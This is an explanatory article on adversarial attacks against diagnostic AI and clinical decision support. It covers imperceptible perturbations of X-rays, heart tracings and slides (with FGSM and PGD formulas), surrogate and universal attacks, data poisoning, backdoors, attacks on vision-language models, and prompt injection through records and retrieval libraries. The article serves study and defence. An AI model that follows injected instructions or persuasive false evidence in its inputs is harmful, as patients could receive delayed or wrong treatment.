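# Adversarial manipulation of diagnostic AI and clinical decision support: the risks to patients

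## What does it mean to manipulate a diagnostic AI?

Adversarial manipulation of a diagnostic AI means deliberately changing what the system reads or learns from so that it gives a wrong output. These systems look for disease in scans and heart tracings, warn that a patient is getting worse, or answer questions about treatment. Most are clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or treatment suggestions.

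In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, for example, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) altered X-rays with a known diagnosis and fed them to image classifiers, models trained to sort pictures into categories. One X-ray was labelled "Infiltration", a hazy shadow in the lung that can mean pneumonia. The researchers altered it in three ways, and each time the classifier returned "No Finding". The images from their most effective method still looked like ordinary X-rays. In the part of the study that tested for a single disease, a clinician gave 95.9% of them the same diagnosis as before.

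Suppose a film like that turns up in a hospital. The X-ray machine sends it to the PACS, the system that stores and distributes medical images, which passes it to the classifier. Someone who can alter the file on the way can make the classifier score a patient with pneumonia as "normal". If the department uses worklist prioritisation, so that radiologists first read the scans an AI marks as urgent, this film stays in the ordinary queue. The LungIMPACT trial tested such a queue at five NHS trusts in England. With the AI ordering the queue, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. The patient with pneumonia would miss out on roughly that 13-hour saving. The radiologist who opens the film will probably see the shadow, because it is still visible to a human eye, unless the AI's "normal" score has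 made them less careful. This scenario combines an alteration made in a laboratory with a queue from a trial that involved no attacker.

### What the tools read, and who uses them

Image classifiers take in the pixels of a scan, and closely related models take in the voltages of a heart tracing. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). This count is a poor measure of how often anyone uses the devices. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of US physicians said they use AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

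Risk scores use vital signs, laboratory results and past diagnoses from the patient's record to calculate a number, such as the chance that the patient will be back in hospital within a month. They are the oldest of the tools and probably the least visible, since they run inside the record system. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

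Language-model assistants take in free text, usually a clinician's question and any accompanying notes or documents. Some are vision-language models, which also accept images and answer in text. Use of these assistants has grown very fast. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians that grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries over that period. About 52% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about topics outside their specialty, where they are least likely to spot a wrong answer.

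Surveys point the same way, though they ask different questions and their percentages are not directly comparable. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported on a November survey by the company Doximity in which more than half of US physicians said they use AI daily. The worldwide figure is lower. In an Elsevier survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, reported in Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*, 49% said they use AI at work. Of those users, 56% frequently or always use general tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 34% for tools built for clinical work. ECRI (2026), an independent US patient safety organisation, points out that general chatbots fall outside medical device regulation.

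Patients use the same chatbots, with no clinician in between. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had done so in the past year. Some use them to diagnose themselves, according to Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). Since January 2026, some of these chatbots have also been able to draw on a patient's own records. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) names ChatGPT Health and Amazon One Medical's assistant among them. Access to records makes the answers more personal, but it also gives an attacker another place to insert malicious content.

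### Attack and ordinary error

All of these tools make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. ECRI asked a chatbot whether it was acceptable to place the return electrode for electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said yes, and following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns. Other chatbots have invented body parts, a kind of fluent fabrication usually called hallucination. A classifier may do worse on a group of patients who were rare in its training data, which is bias, or it may misread a film that is blurred because the patient moved. These failures are unintentional, so they are not manipulation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction by leaving inaccuracy that comes from flaws in design or implementation out of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

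The difference between manipulation and ordinary error is clear in principle but hard to see in clinical practice, because a single wrong output looks the same whatever caused it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario. An insider adds about 250 altered images to a training set of a million, and the trained model misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. Staff mistake the pattern for a familiar health disparity, and someone discovers the cause years later while reviewing old cases.

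Errors caused by manipulation differ from ordinary errors in where they fall. Ordinary errors cluster where the data are sparse or the image is poor, so a hospital can estimate their rate by running the model on a representative set of past cases. That rate is of little use for predicting errors under attack, because an attacker picks the case and looks for inputs that a representative sample almost never contains.

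Pal and colleagues found that a classifier that scores well on untouched films can still fail under attack. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher disease score to a randomly chosen sick patient's film than to a randomly chosen healthy person's. A perfect classifier scores 1 and a coin flip 0.5. In a test for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), a DenseNet classifier scored 0.79 on untouched films and a ResNet classifier 0.76, so a buyer would pick DenseNet. A simple one-step attack then lowered DenseNet's score to 0.50 but ResNet's only to 0.73. ResNet is not a safe choice either, because the same attack lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.52 when the task was to recognise many diseases at once.

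Tests on clean data can also miss a backdoor, a fault that an attacker plants by tampering with training and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model can pass its tests as well as a sound one. NIST also describes a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack, so a developer who tunes only for the clean score may make the model easier to attack. On this view, responsible practice includes a separate test with hostile inputs. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) traces that demand to a 2019 roadmap by Wiens and colleagues, and takes it to mean that nobody should deploy a clinical model without such a test, though the model need not survive the strongest known attack.

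### Where an attacker can get in

The earliest opportunity to manipulate a diagnostic AI is through its training data. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false or altered examples before the model is finished, and every hospital that installs the model also installs the fault. The attacker must reach the data at the right time, perhaps months before any patient is affected, but may never access a hospital's live systems. A backdoor is more demanding. NIST notes that the attacker must control both the training examples and the later input that carries the trigger.

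In the X-ray case, the attacker alters the input. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model misreads it. Such a small change can have a large effect because of how classifiers draw their boundaries. With a language model, the attacker can use prompt injection, which is text placed in the model's input to change its answer against the user's interest. Attacks on the input typically affect one patient at a time, and the attacker needs access to that patient's scan, record or conversation.

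An attacker can also alter the documents that a system looks up. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model fetches documents from a library and bases its answer on them. An attacker who alters a guideline in that library reaches every clinician whose question brings it up, without needing access to a patient's record. The altered page may contain a false dose, or it may contain instructions to the model. Planting such instructions in material the model reads, rather than typing them as the user, is called indirect prompt injection. A patient's record can also contain them.

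The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the opening they use. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to an image will move the score most. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Many real situations lie in between. For example, an attacker might know a product's general design but not its parameters.

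Pal and colleagues' attack is a white-box one. It passes the classifier's error signal back through the image generator, which requires access to the classifier itself, and they leave transfer to independently trained models for future work. Their figures are best taken as a worst case for the models they tested. But according to NIST, recent black-box methods can fool a classifier that the attacker can only query, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, work out the alteration on that, and try it on the real target. Some attackers use no mathematics. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages in which the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

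### Counting the failures

A false negative is a sick patient whom the system scores as healthy, and a false positive is a healthy person whom it scores as sick. In the invented counts below, a classifier is tested on 200 films, and an attacker alters only the 100 that show disease.

| Films | Scored abnormal | Scored normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with disease, untouched | 90 | 10 false negatives |
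| The same 100, altered | 30 | 70 false negatives |
| 100 healthy, untouched | 5 false positives | 95 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the effect a study counts as success, so the table gives two possible rates. If any wrong score on an altered film counts, the rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%. But the classifier had already missed 10 of the 100 films before they were altered. If it still missed those 10 afterward, the attacker turned 60 of 90 right answers into wrong ones, a rate of 67%. The gap between the two rates would be much wider with a weaker classifier.

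The table also shows why average accuracy can hide an attack. Before the attack, the classifier is right on 185 of 200 films, or 92.5%. If an attacker alters one film to harm a particular patient, accuracy drops to 92.0%, too small a change for a monitoring dashboard to detect.

Published definitions differ in this way. For a single disease, Pal and colleagues count any output that disagrees with the correct label, so an attack can be counted as successful on films the classifier had already misread. Their definition for many diseases at once is much stricter, requiring every disease originally present to disappear from the output. If a film shows both fluid and a collapsed lung, an attack that hides only the collapse has failed by that definition, though the patient could still come to harm.

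We also can't tell from a success rate whether the altered film still shows the same disease. If the alteration has removed the shadow, the classifier is right to report a clear lung. The clinician's review in Pal and colleagues' study is important for this reason, and it supports the many-disease result less strongly than the single-disease one. The clinician's reading stayed the same for only 73.8% of the many-disease images, so the alteration may have changed what a clinician would see in about a quarter of them. The researchers want several radiologists to repeat the review.

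### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

A false negative leads most directly to a delayed diagnosis. Wrong treatment can follow when the system names the wrong disease or suggests the wrong drug or dose. Pal and colleagues' most effective method caused one film labelled as effusion (fluid around the lung) to be read as emphysema, a disease of the air sacs that needs quite different care. The remaining harm is misprioritisation, in which the system places a patient too low in the queue. That patient may not be the one whose data the attacker altered. The same method produced false disease readings for three films labelled as normal, and in a live queue each false alarm would push another patient back.

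The effect of moving a scan up or down the reporting queue depends on the rest of the hospital. In the LungIMPACT trial, faster X-ray reports did not lead to faster cancer diagnoses. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days with AI prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients still had to wait for CT scans and clinic appointments. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, concluded that hospitals should leave worklist prioritisation out of chest X-ray AI in this setting. By the same reasoning, an attacker who only moved a suspected lung cancer down the queue would probably have changed little. The trial's findings do not apply to a collapsed lung or a bleed in the brain, where a delay of hours matters.

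Delays were longer when people missed the cancer too. Patients waited a median of 38 days for their diagnosis when both the AI and the radiologist had classified the X-ray as abnormal, and 177 days when both had classified it as normal. That gap overstates the delay an attacker could cause, because X-rays miss about one lung cancer in five and some of those films showed no sign of cancer. A group of 53 patients, whose X-rays the AI flagged but whose radiologists did not report an abnormality, is more informative. They waited a median of 106 days. The AI's flag was the only warning for these patients, and manipulating the X-ray would have removed it.

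## How can a change too small to see alter an AI's reading of a scan or heart tracing?

An attacker can remove such a flag while leaving the shadow visible on the film. A classifier produces its score by combining small contributions from tens of thousands of pixels. If the attacker makes each pixel lighter or darker, whichever lowers the score, by an amount too small to see, the combined effect can turn a high-confidence "abnormal" into "normal". The same approach works on a heart tracing, where the numbers are voltages instead of shades of grey.

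### How tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier that could read an X-ray is a linear model. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for disease. A brighter pixel raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The model converts the score $s$ into a probability of disease with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of +2 gives 0.88.

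Suppose the film is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, which makes 50,176 pixels. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every weight has a size of 0.01, and some are positive and some negative. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00008, but there are 50,176 of them (ignoring any pixels that are already fully black or white):

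$$50{,}176 \times 0.01 \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 3.9$$

A film that scored +2 now scores about −1.9, and the probability of disease falls from 0.88 to 0.13.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel gets brighter or darker at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The remaining effect typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 224 here, so the score moves by about 224 × 0.01 × 2/255, or 0.02. The coordinated change moves the score 224 times as far. This gap widens with resolution. If the weights stay the same size, doubling the film's width and height quadruples the attacker's effect but only doubles the effect of noise.

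Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which have no single fixed weight for each pixel. The attacker instead uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. For small enough changes, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradient as its weights. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) describe the usual explanation, which is that adversarial examples come from the nearly linear pieces that make up a complex network. They add that the cause is not overfitting or unfinished training, so a developer can't expect to remove the problem just by training longer.

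Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the best-known one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $y$ is the correct label. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and $\epsilon$ is the most any pixel may change. The formula produces the pattern of darkening and brightening described above when applied to a diseased film in the linear example with $\epsilon$ set to 2/255.

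One big step can fail to fool a real network because the gradient changes along the way. Iterative methods, most commonly projected gradient descent, take many small steps. They recalculate the gradient after each one and pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on a skin cancer classifier that was right on 87.6% of unaltered images. With the limit set at 1/255, the one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 30.0% and projected gradient descent to 0.4%.

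Both of these methods tailor the change to a single image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern, which the attacker works out in advance from many images to try to make the AI misread all of them. The attacker can then add it to a new patient's scan without further calculation. An adversarial patch is also reusable, but it covers a small part of the image with pixels of any brightness, so people can see it.

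Changes too small to see leave the signs of disease in place. Forging a scan's content, for example by adding or erasing a tumour, is a different technique because it also changes what a clinician would see.

### The first medical experiments

Finlayson and colleagues were among the first to test these attacks on medical images. They built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. The first checked photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a referral, the second checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the third checked close-up photographs of skin for melanoma. All three used the ResNet-50 network design and public images.

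The researchers attacked each classifier with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, first with full access to the classifier. Then they built the attack on a separately trained copy of the same design and tried the altered images on the original. An attack that still works on the original is said to transfer. They also tested adversarial patches. As a control, they made ordinary patches from real images that the classifier had placed most confidently in the class the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of images that each classifier got right.

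| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, built on a copy | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, full access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, built on a copy | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

An accuracy of 0% means the attacks steered the classifiers to the wrong answer every time. Merely spoiling the images would have left a two-way classifier with some right answers by luck. The classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%, so a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a human would have caught none of them.

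The ordinary patches show that covering part of the picture explains little of the damage. Adversarial patches are visible, but Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could attach one to a camera lens. Every photograph would then be altered before it reached the hospital's computers, so a check for later tampering with the file would find nothing wrong.

The results are limited because the researchers judged for themselves that the small changes were invisible, without formally testing this with clinicians, and because the copies shared the target's design, which makes attacks transfer more easily. The study still shaped later research in the field, and in 2019 Finlayson and a partly different group of co-authors published an article on the subject in *Science*.

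The methods above move each voltage reading in a heart tracing up or down separately, which leaves small square steps in the line that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, avoided these steps by smoothing the change along the tracing. They attacked a network that classifies heart rhythms from single-lead recordings, the kind a wearable device makes. The network misclassified the altered rhythms, and the experts who examined the tracings could not see the changes.

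### When an attack transfers and when it fails

Attackers who lack the manufacturer's model can build the attack on a substitute, known as a surrogate. Models that do the same task tend to separate sick from healthy in similar ways, so a change that alters the surrogate's reading of a scan will often alter the manufacturer's model's reading too.

How often this happens depends on how much the two models have in common. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and small images of lymph-node tissue. They randomly split each set of training images in half and trained the surrogate on either the same half as the target or the other half. They also varied the network design. Each pixel could change by 1% of the full brightness range in either direction, the strongest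 setting at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. The table gives the target's AUROC (0.5 is chance level).

| Surrogate compared with target | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
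| Different design, different images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Earlier medical studies of transfer, including Finlayson's, had tested only surrogates that learned from the same images as the target. By Bortsova and colleagues' figures, such studies overstate the danger from an outsider who can't get the manufacturer's data. Even so, the attack in the bottom row lowered the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.20. A real outsider's attack might have less effect, since the surrogate's and target's images came from the same collection and a company's private scans could look quite different. Having fewer images also weakens the attack. In the eye task, halving the number of images the surrogate learned from, while keeping them different from the target's and the design the same, raised the target's AUROC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75.

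The starting point of training mattered at least as much. Developers often take a network already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs, and adapt it to scans. This pre-training raised the eye classifier's AUROC on untouched images from 0.86 to 0.94, but it also made the classifier far easier to attack with a surrogate that had been pre-trained the same way. Such attacks cut its AUROC to 0.00 when the two networks had the same design and to 0.24 when they didn't. When the surrogate had started from random values instead, the classifier's AUROC stayed at or above 0.80.

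Keeping the training data private did not prevent this effect. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained eye classifier on only 3,906 images and attacked it using a pre-trained surrogate that was not trained on any of them. When the two models had the same design, the target's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The attack barely affected the same kind of target without pre-training, but that model's AUROC was only 0.61 before the attack, so it would have been of little use to a hospital.

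The pattern did not hold for the lymph-node images, where pre-training did not improve accuracy and, in the main experiment, attacks transferred less well between pre-trained models than between the others. Bortsova and colleagues think the risk comes from features that both models keep from ImageNet, which would explain why it grows with the benefit of pre-training. If they are right, developers face a difficult choice, because the pre-training that most improves a classifier is also the easiest for an attacker to copy.

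Bortsova and colleagues did not let the attacker query the target, so these results do not cover the query-based attacks that NIST describes.

### Does a different kind of network resist?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are convolutional networks, which build up a reading from local features such as edges. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and weighs the relationships between all of them. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, tested whether this difference affects vulnerability to attack. They trained one network of each kind to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on digitised tissue slides from 897 patients, then tested both on slides from a separate group of 249 patients. On unaltered slides the two performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 for the convolutional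 network and 0.958 for the transformer.

The researchers then attacked both models with projected gradient descent at three strengths. As the attacks grew stronger, the convolutional network's AUROC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429, while the transformer's fell only to 0.944, 0.908 and 0.827. In a harder task, telling apart two types of stomach cancer, the strongest attack lowered the convolutional network's AUROC from 0.782 to 0.000. In a blinded test, observers began to notice the noise only when it was more than 80 times as strong as in the strongest of these attacks.

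The worked example suggests why the transformer resisted attack better. Its gradients were consistently smaller than the convolutional network's, and smaller gradients work like smaller weights, so the same change to every pixel moves the score less. Size and extra training data do not seem to be the reason, because a larger convolutional network trained on more images was no safer than the original. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that large-scale use of AI in pathology should rely on transformers.

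That advice looks weaker now. The transformer's advantage nearly disappeared when the study's tests used a much stronger change, close to the limit of what people can see. At that strength, projected gradient descent attacks succeeded on 64.0% of images against the convolutional network and 60.9% against the transformer.

In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a universal perturbation on a transformer, UNI2-h. This is a pathology foundation model, a large general-purpose network that other software uses to extract features from slides. They looked for a pattern that made the features of an altered image as different as possible from those of the original, rather than one that caused a particular wrong diagnosis. They then tried the same pattern on six other foundation models.

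All seven models lost accuracy, by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points on a set of tumour images not used to make the pattern. The pattern also worked on two convolutional networks. The accuracy of one, KimiaNet, fell from 92.8% to 46.9% on another outside dataset.

This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because Wang and colleagues' pattern could shift a pixel by up to 20 brightness levels out of 255, far more than the three attacks that the kidney-cancer transformer mostly withstood. A transformer probably helps against the smallest changes, but an attacker can make larger ones that people still can't see, and a universal pattern has to be made only once. The pattern was less effective on smooth muscle, which is fairly uniform, so the damage also depends on the type of tissue.

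### Are medical images easier to attack than ordinary photographs?

Ma and colleagues argued that medical image classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs. They used the same three kinds of image as Finlayson's group and had full access to the classifiers. Every iterative attack they tried brought accuracy below 1% without changing any pixel by more than 1/255 of the full intensity range. They noted that attacks on everyday photographs often need a limit above 8/255.

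Ma and colleagues give two reasons why small changes can mislead networks that read medical images. The images are full of fine biological texture, so the areas where a small change affects the output can be unusually large. The second reason, which they consider more important, is that developers take networks designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories and use them for much simpler medical questions. A network with far more capacity than it needs can have a loss, the measure of its error, that climbs steeply around each image, so that a tiny change causes a large error. Ma and colleagues plotted the loss around sample images and found it much steeper for the medical ones. A more direct test would be to train smaller networks on the same scans and see whether they are harder to mislead.

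The comparison with photographs is also imperfect, because the figure of 8/255 comes from targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. The main medical classifiers chose between two labels, so any wrong label was enough. The study's results suggest that the number of labels matters. The attack on the chest X-ray task became easier when the researchers added a third and then a fourth diagnosis and still counted any wrong answer as a success.

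Bortsova and colleagues dispute the claim for a different reason. Ma's group measured how small a change is enough for an attacker who has the model. Bortsova's group found that when the attacker doesn't have the model, the changes became visible before the attacks were highly effective, and concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack in this way. They also point out that under the same numerical limit, noise was almost invisible on retinal photographs and tissue slides but faintly visible on chest X-rays. A fair comparison would therefore have to match images by how noticeable the changes are to people.

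Someone with full access to a medical classifier can usually defeat it with extremely small changes, but nobody has shown that an outsider finds scans easier to attack than photographs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026) still repeats the broader claim from earlier work that medical images are easier to attack, citing how standardised they are and how similar their backgrounds look.

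Ma and colleagues also found that altered medical images were easier to detect than altered photographs, because the attacks disturbed the network's internal features over wide areas outside the diseased tissue. Simple detectors that used those features separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. However, the attackers in this test were not trying to avoid detection, and the researchers expect attacks concentrated on the diseased area to be harder to catch.

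### Attacks on models that look at images and write text

By 2026 researchers had moved on to vision-language models. Companies keep the inner workings of the best-known ones private, so an outside attacker has to design the change on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. The usual surrogate is CLIP, an openly available model that matches pictures with captions.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, studied why such attacks often fail to transfer to other models. They found that different models rely on largely different parts of the same picture. The most important fifth of the picture for one model typically overlapped by only 10% to 16% with the most important fifth for another. An attack that concentrates on the parts most important for CLIP may therefore miss those most important for the target model. Their attack makes its largest changes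 in the regions that best match a written description of the image, since any model that has to describe the image is more likely to rely on them.

Researchers tested such changes on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded, using 100 chest X-rays, 25 each of normal lungs, COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and lung opacity (a general term for abnormal hazy areas). The average limit on the changes was 8/255 per pixel, and the attacker never queried GPT-4.1 while making them. The model misdiagnosed 61% of the altered X-rays. In one case, it correctly identified lung opacity in the original X-ray with high confidence. After the X-ray was altered, it diagnosed COVID-19, also with high confidence, and described a matching pattern of shadows.

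GPT-4.1 would probably have made some of the errors in that 61% without the attack. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the same films it misdiagnosed before they altered them. With four equally common diagnoses, random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, and lung opacity and COVID-19 are hard to tell apart even on a good film. The example proves that the attack can change a diagnosis, but we can't tell from the study how often it did.

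There is better evidence that newer models remain open to this kind of attack, though it comes from everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger version that combined three surrogates. It spoiled the model's caption for 80.0% of images with GPT-4o and 81.7% with the much newer GPT-5.4. The later model was better at understanding pictures but no safer. These results don't establish how GPT-5.4 would do on altered X-rays.

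In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) describe MedFocusLeak, an attack that changes only the background of a scan and leaves the diagnostically important part alone. It is designed to draw the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to each region, away from the disease. They tested it on six vision-language models, using 1,000 images that included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and skin photographs. In one case, a model that had described a possible tumour on a brain MRI reported the altered scan as completely normal.

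Another AI model judged most of the results by comparing each model's answers before and after the change and scoring how misleading the new diagnosis was, from 0 to 1. On chest X-rays, three openly available models scored between 0.71 and 0.80, GPT-5 scored 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.43. MedVLM-R1, a small medical model that reasons before answering, scored lower still, at 0.38. These scores rate severity, so 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the diagnoses changed. They suggest that the attack affected the two commercial models less than the three open ones.

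Ghosh and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but three medical interns in their own evaluation gave the altered images an average of 3.5 out of 5 for quality, on a scale where 3 meant noticeable changes and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original. The limit on the changes was 16/255, twice that of the GPT-4.1 study. When the researchers lowered it to 4/255, the severity score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 for one open model and from 0.48 to 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For now, attackers who can't see inside a commercial model seem to have to accept a weaker effect if they want the changes to be well hidden.

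These attacks disturb how the model represents the whole image. An attacker can also put written instructions in an image that the model follows, which doesn't require a gradient.

### How deliberate changes differ from ordinary noise

From the worked example, we would expect the direction of the changes to matter far more than their size. Bortsova and colleagues tested this on real classifiers by taking the changes their attack had calculated and scattering them at random across the image, which kept the values the same but put them in the wrong places. In the eye task, the iterative attack lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.56, while the scattered version lowered it only to 0.85. For chest X-rays and lymph-node images, scattering removed the effect entirely.

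Noise and artefacts in a hospital are often much larger than this, and they can do serious harm without any attacker. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 40 kinds of noise and artefact affected five vision-language models, at five levels from slight to severe. Some, such as blur, compression and poor contrast, can affect any picture. Others are specific to one type of machine, such as the streaks that metal implants cause on a CT scan.

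The results varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of questions about clean medical images correctly, the best score of the five, but lost 36.1 percentage points when the images were degraded. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. MedGemma, a specialised medical model, lost only 3.1 points. Even the best model was wrong on about a third of the questions about clean images, which puts the GPT-4.1 result in context.

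The effect also depended on the task. After Cui and colleagues gave MedGemma extra training to mark where something is on a scan, it was right 65.4% of the time on clean images and 22.3% on degraded ones. The quality of written captions appeared to fall much less, but the researchers scored them mainly by how many words and phrases they shared with a reference text. Losing the word "no" before "fracture" would barely change a caption's score, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the captions were still safe to rely on.

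How well a model handles ordinary noise is a poor guide to how well it resists attack, and so is its score on clean images. The classifiers that Bortsova and colleagues tested would have passed a noise test easily, yet their performance collapsed when changes of the same size were placed to mislead them. Some developers therefore train a model on adversarial images to make it more resistant. Hospital staff may not notice an attack, because a well-made adversarial film looks like a good one, whereas a radiographer can often see that a film is blurred and repeat it.

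## How can text hidden in a message, record or image change an AI's medical advice?

An attacker can mislead a language model by adding text to its input, without needing the model's gradients or a surrogate model. The text might be a sentence added to a patient's message, hidden in a referral letter or printed faintly on a scan. The model processes it with the rest of the input, and the person who asked the question may never see it. This is called prompt injection, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers both prompt injection and attacks that tamper with a model's training.

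### Why a model can't reliably tell orders from information

When a clinician asks an AI assistant to summarise a new patient's referral letter and suggest a treatment, the software joins the developer's standing instructions (for example, which topics to refuse), the clinician's question and the letter into one text. It then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and anything earlier in the sequence can influence the next token, regardless of who wrote it.

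Conventional software keeps its program and its data apart. If somebody types a command into the box for a patient's surname, a well-built database stores it as text and doesn't run it. A language model has no such separation, because its instructions and its data are both made of words. Developers put markers between the parts of the sequence and train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a file or web page. The trained model strongly tends to respect this ranking, but it can fail to do so. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, argue that the problem is probably fundamental to language models for this reason. The attacker changes the instructions, and the model follows them as its developers trained it to do.

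Medical records make the sorting even harder because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as stopping a blood thinner before surgery, repeating a scan in six weeks or never giving penicillin. An assistant that ignored them all would be dangerous, so it has to judge which instructions are genuine.

The usual distinction between direct and indirect injection doesn't fit medicine well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "direct" for attacks in which the user is the attacker, but a patient is more likely to be the victim. If someone inserts text into a patient's message on its way to the model, the text arrives as part of the user's request, and training the model to treat web pages as untrusted won't help.

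### Commands and persuasion

The simplest injected text is a command to give a certain answer. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attackers could insert such commands by editing a Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. As models became less vulnerable to plain commands, attackers adopted methods that swindlers use on people. One 2025 attack on ChatGPT used what looked like a routine work email about a company restructuring. The email included an assurance that the assistant had permission to look up and submit an employee's details, and the attack worked in 50% of tests.

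In a medical conversation, persuasive text might resemble a specialist's opinion or a summary of trials that never took place. It need not contain any instructions for the model. If the model relies on the false evidence, its ordinary medical reasoning leads it to recommend the wrong treatment.

Persuasive text is harder to filter out than a direct command. OpenAI notes that programs that screen a model's input for malicious instructions usually miss these more developed attacks, because catching them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. If the text cites a trial to support a medical claim, the filter would have to check that the trial exists and found what the text describes.

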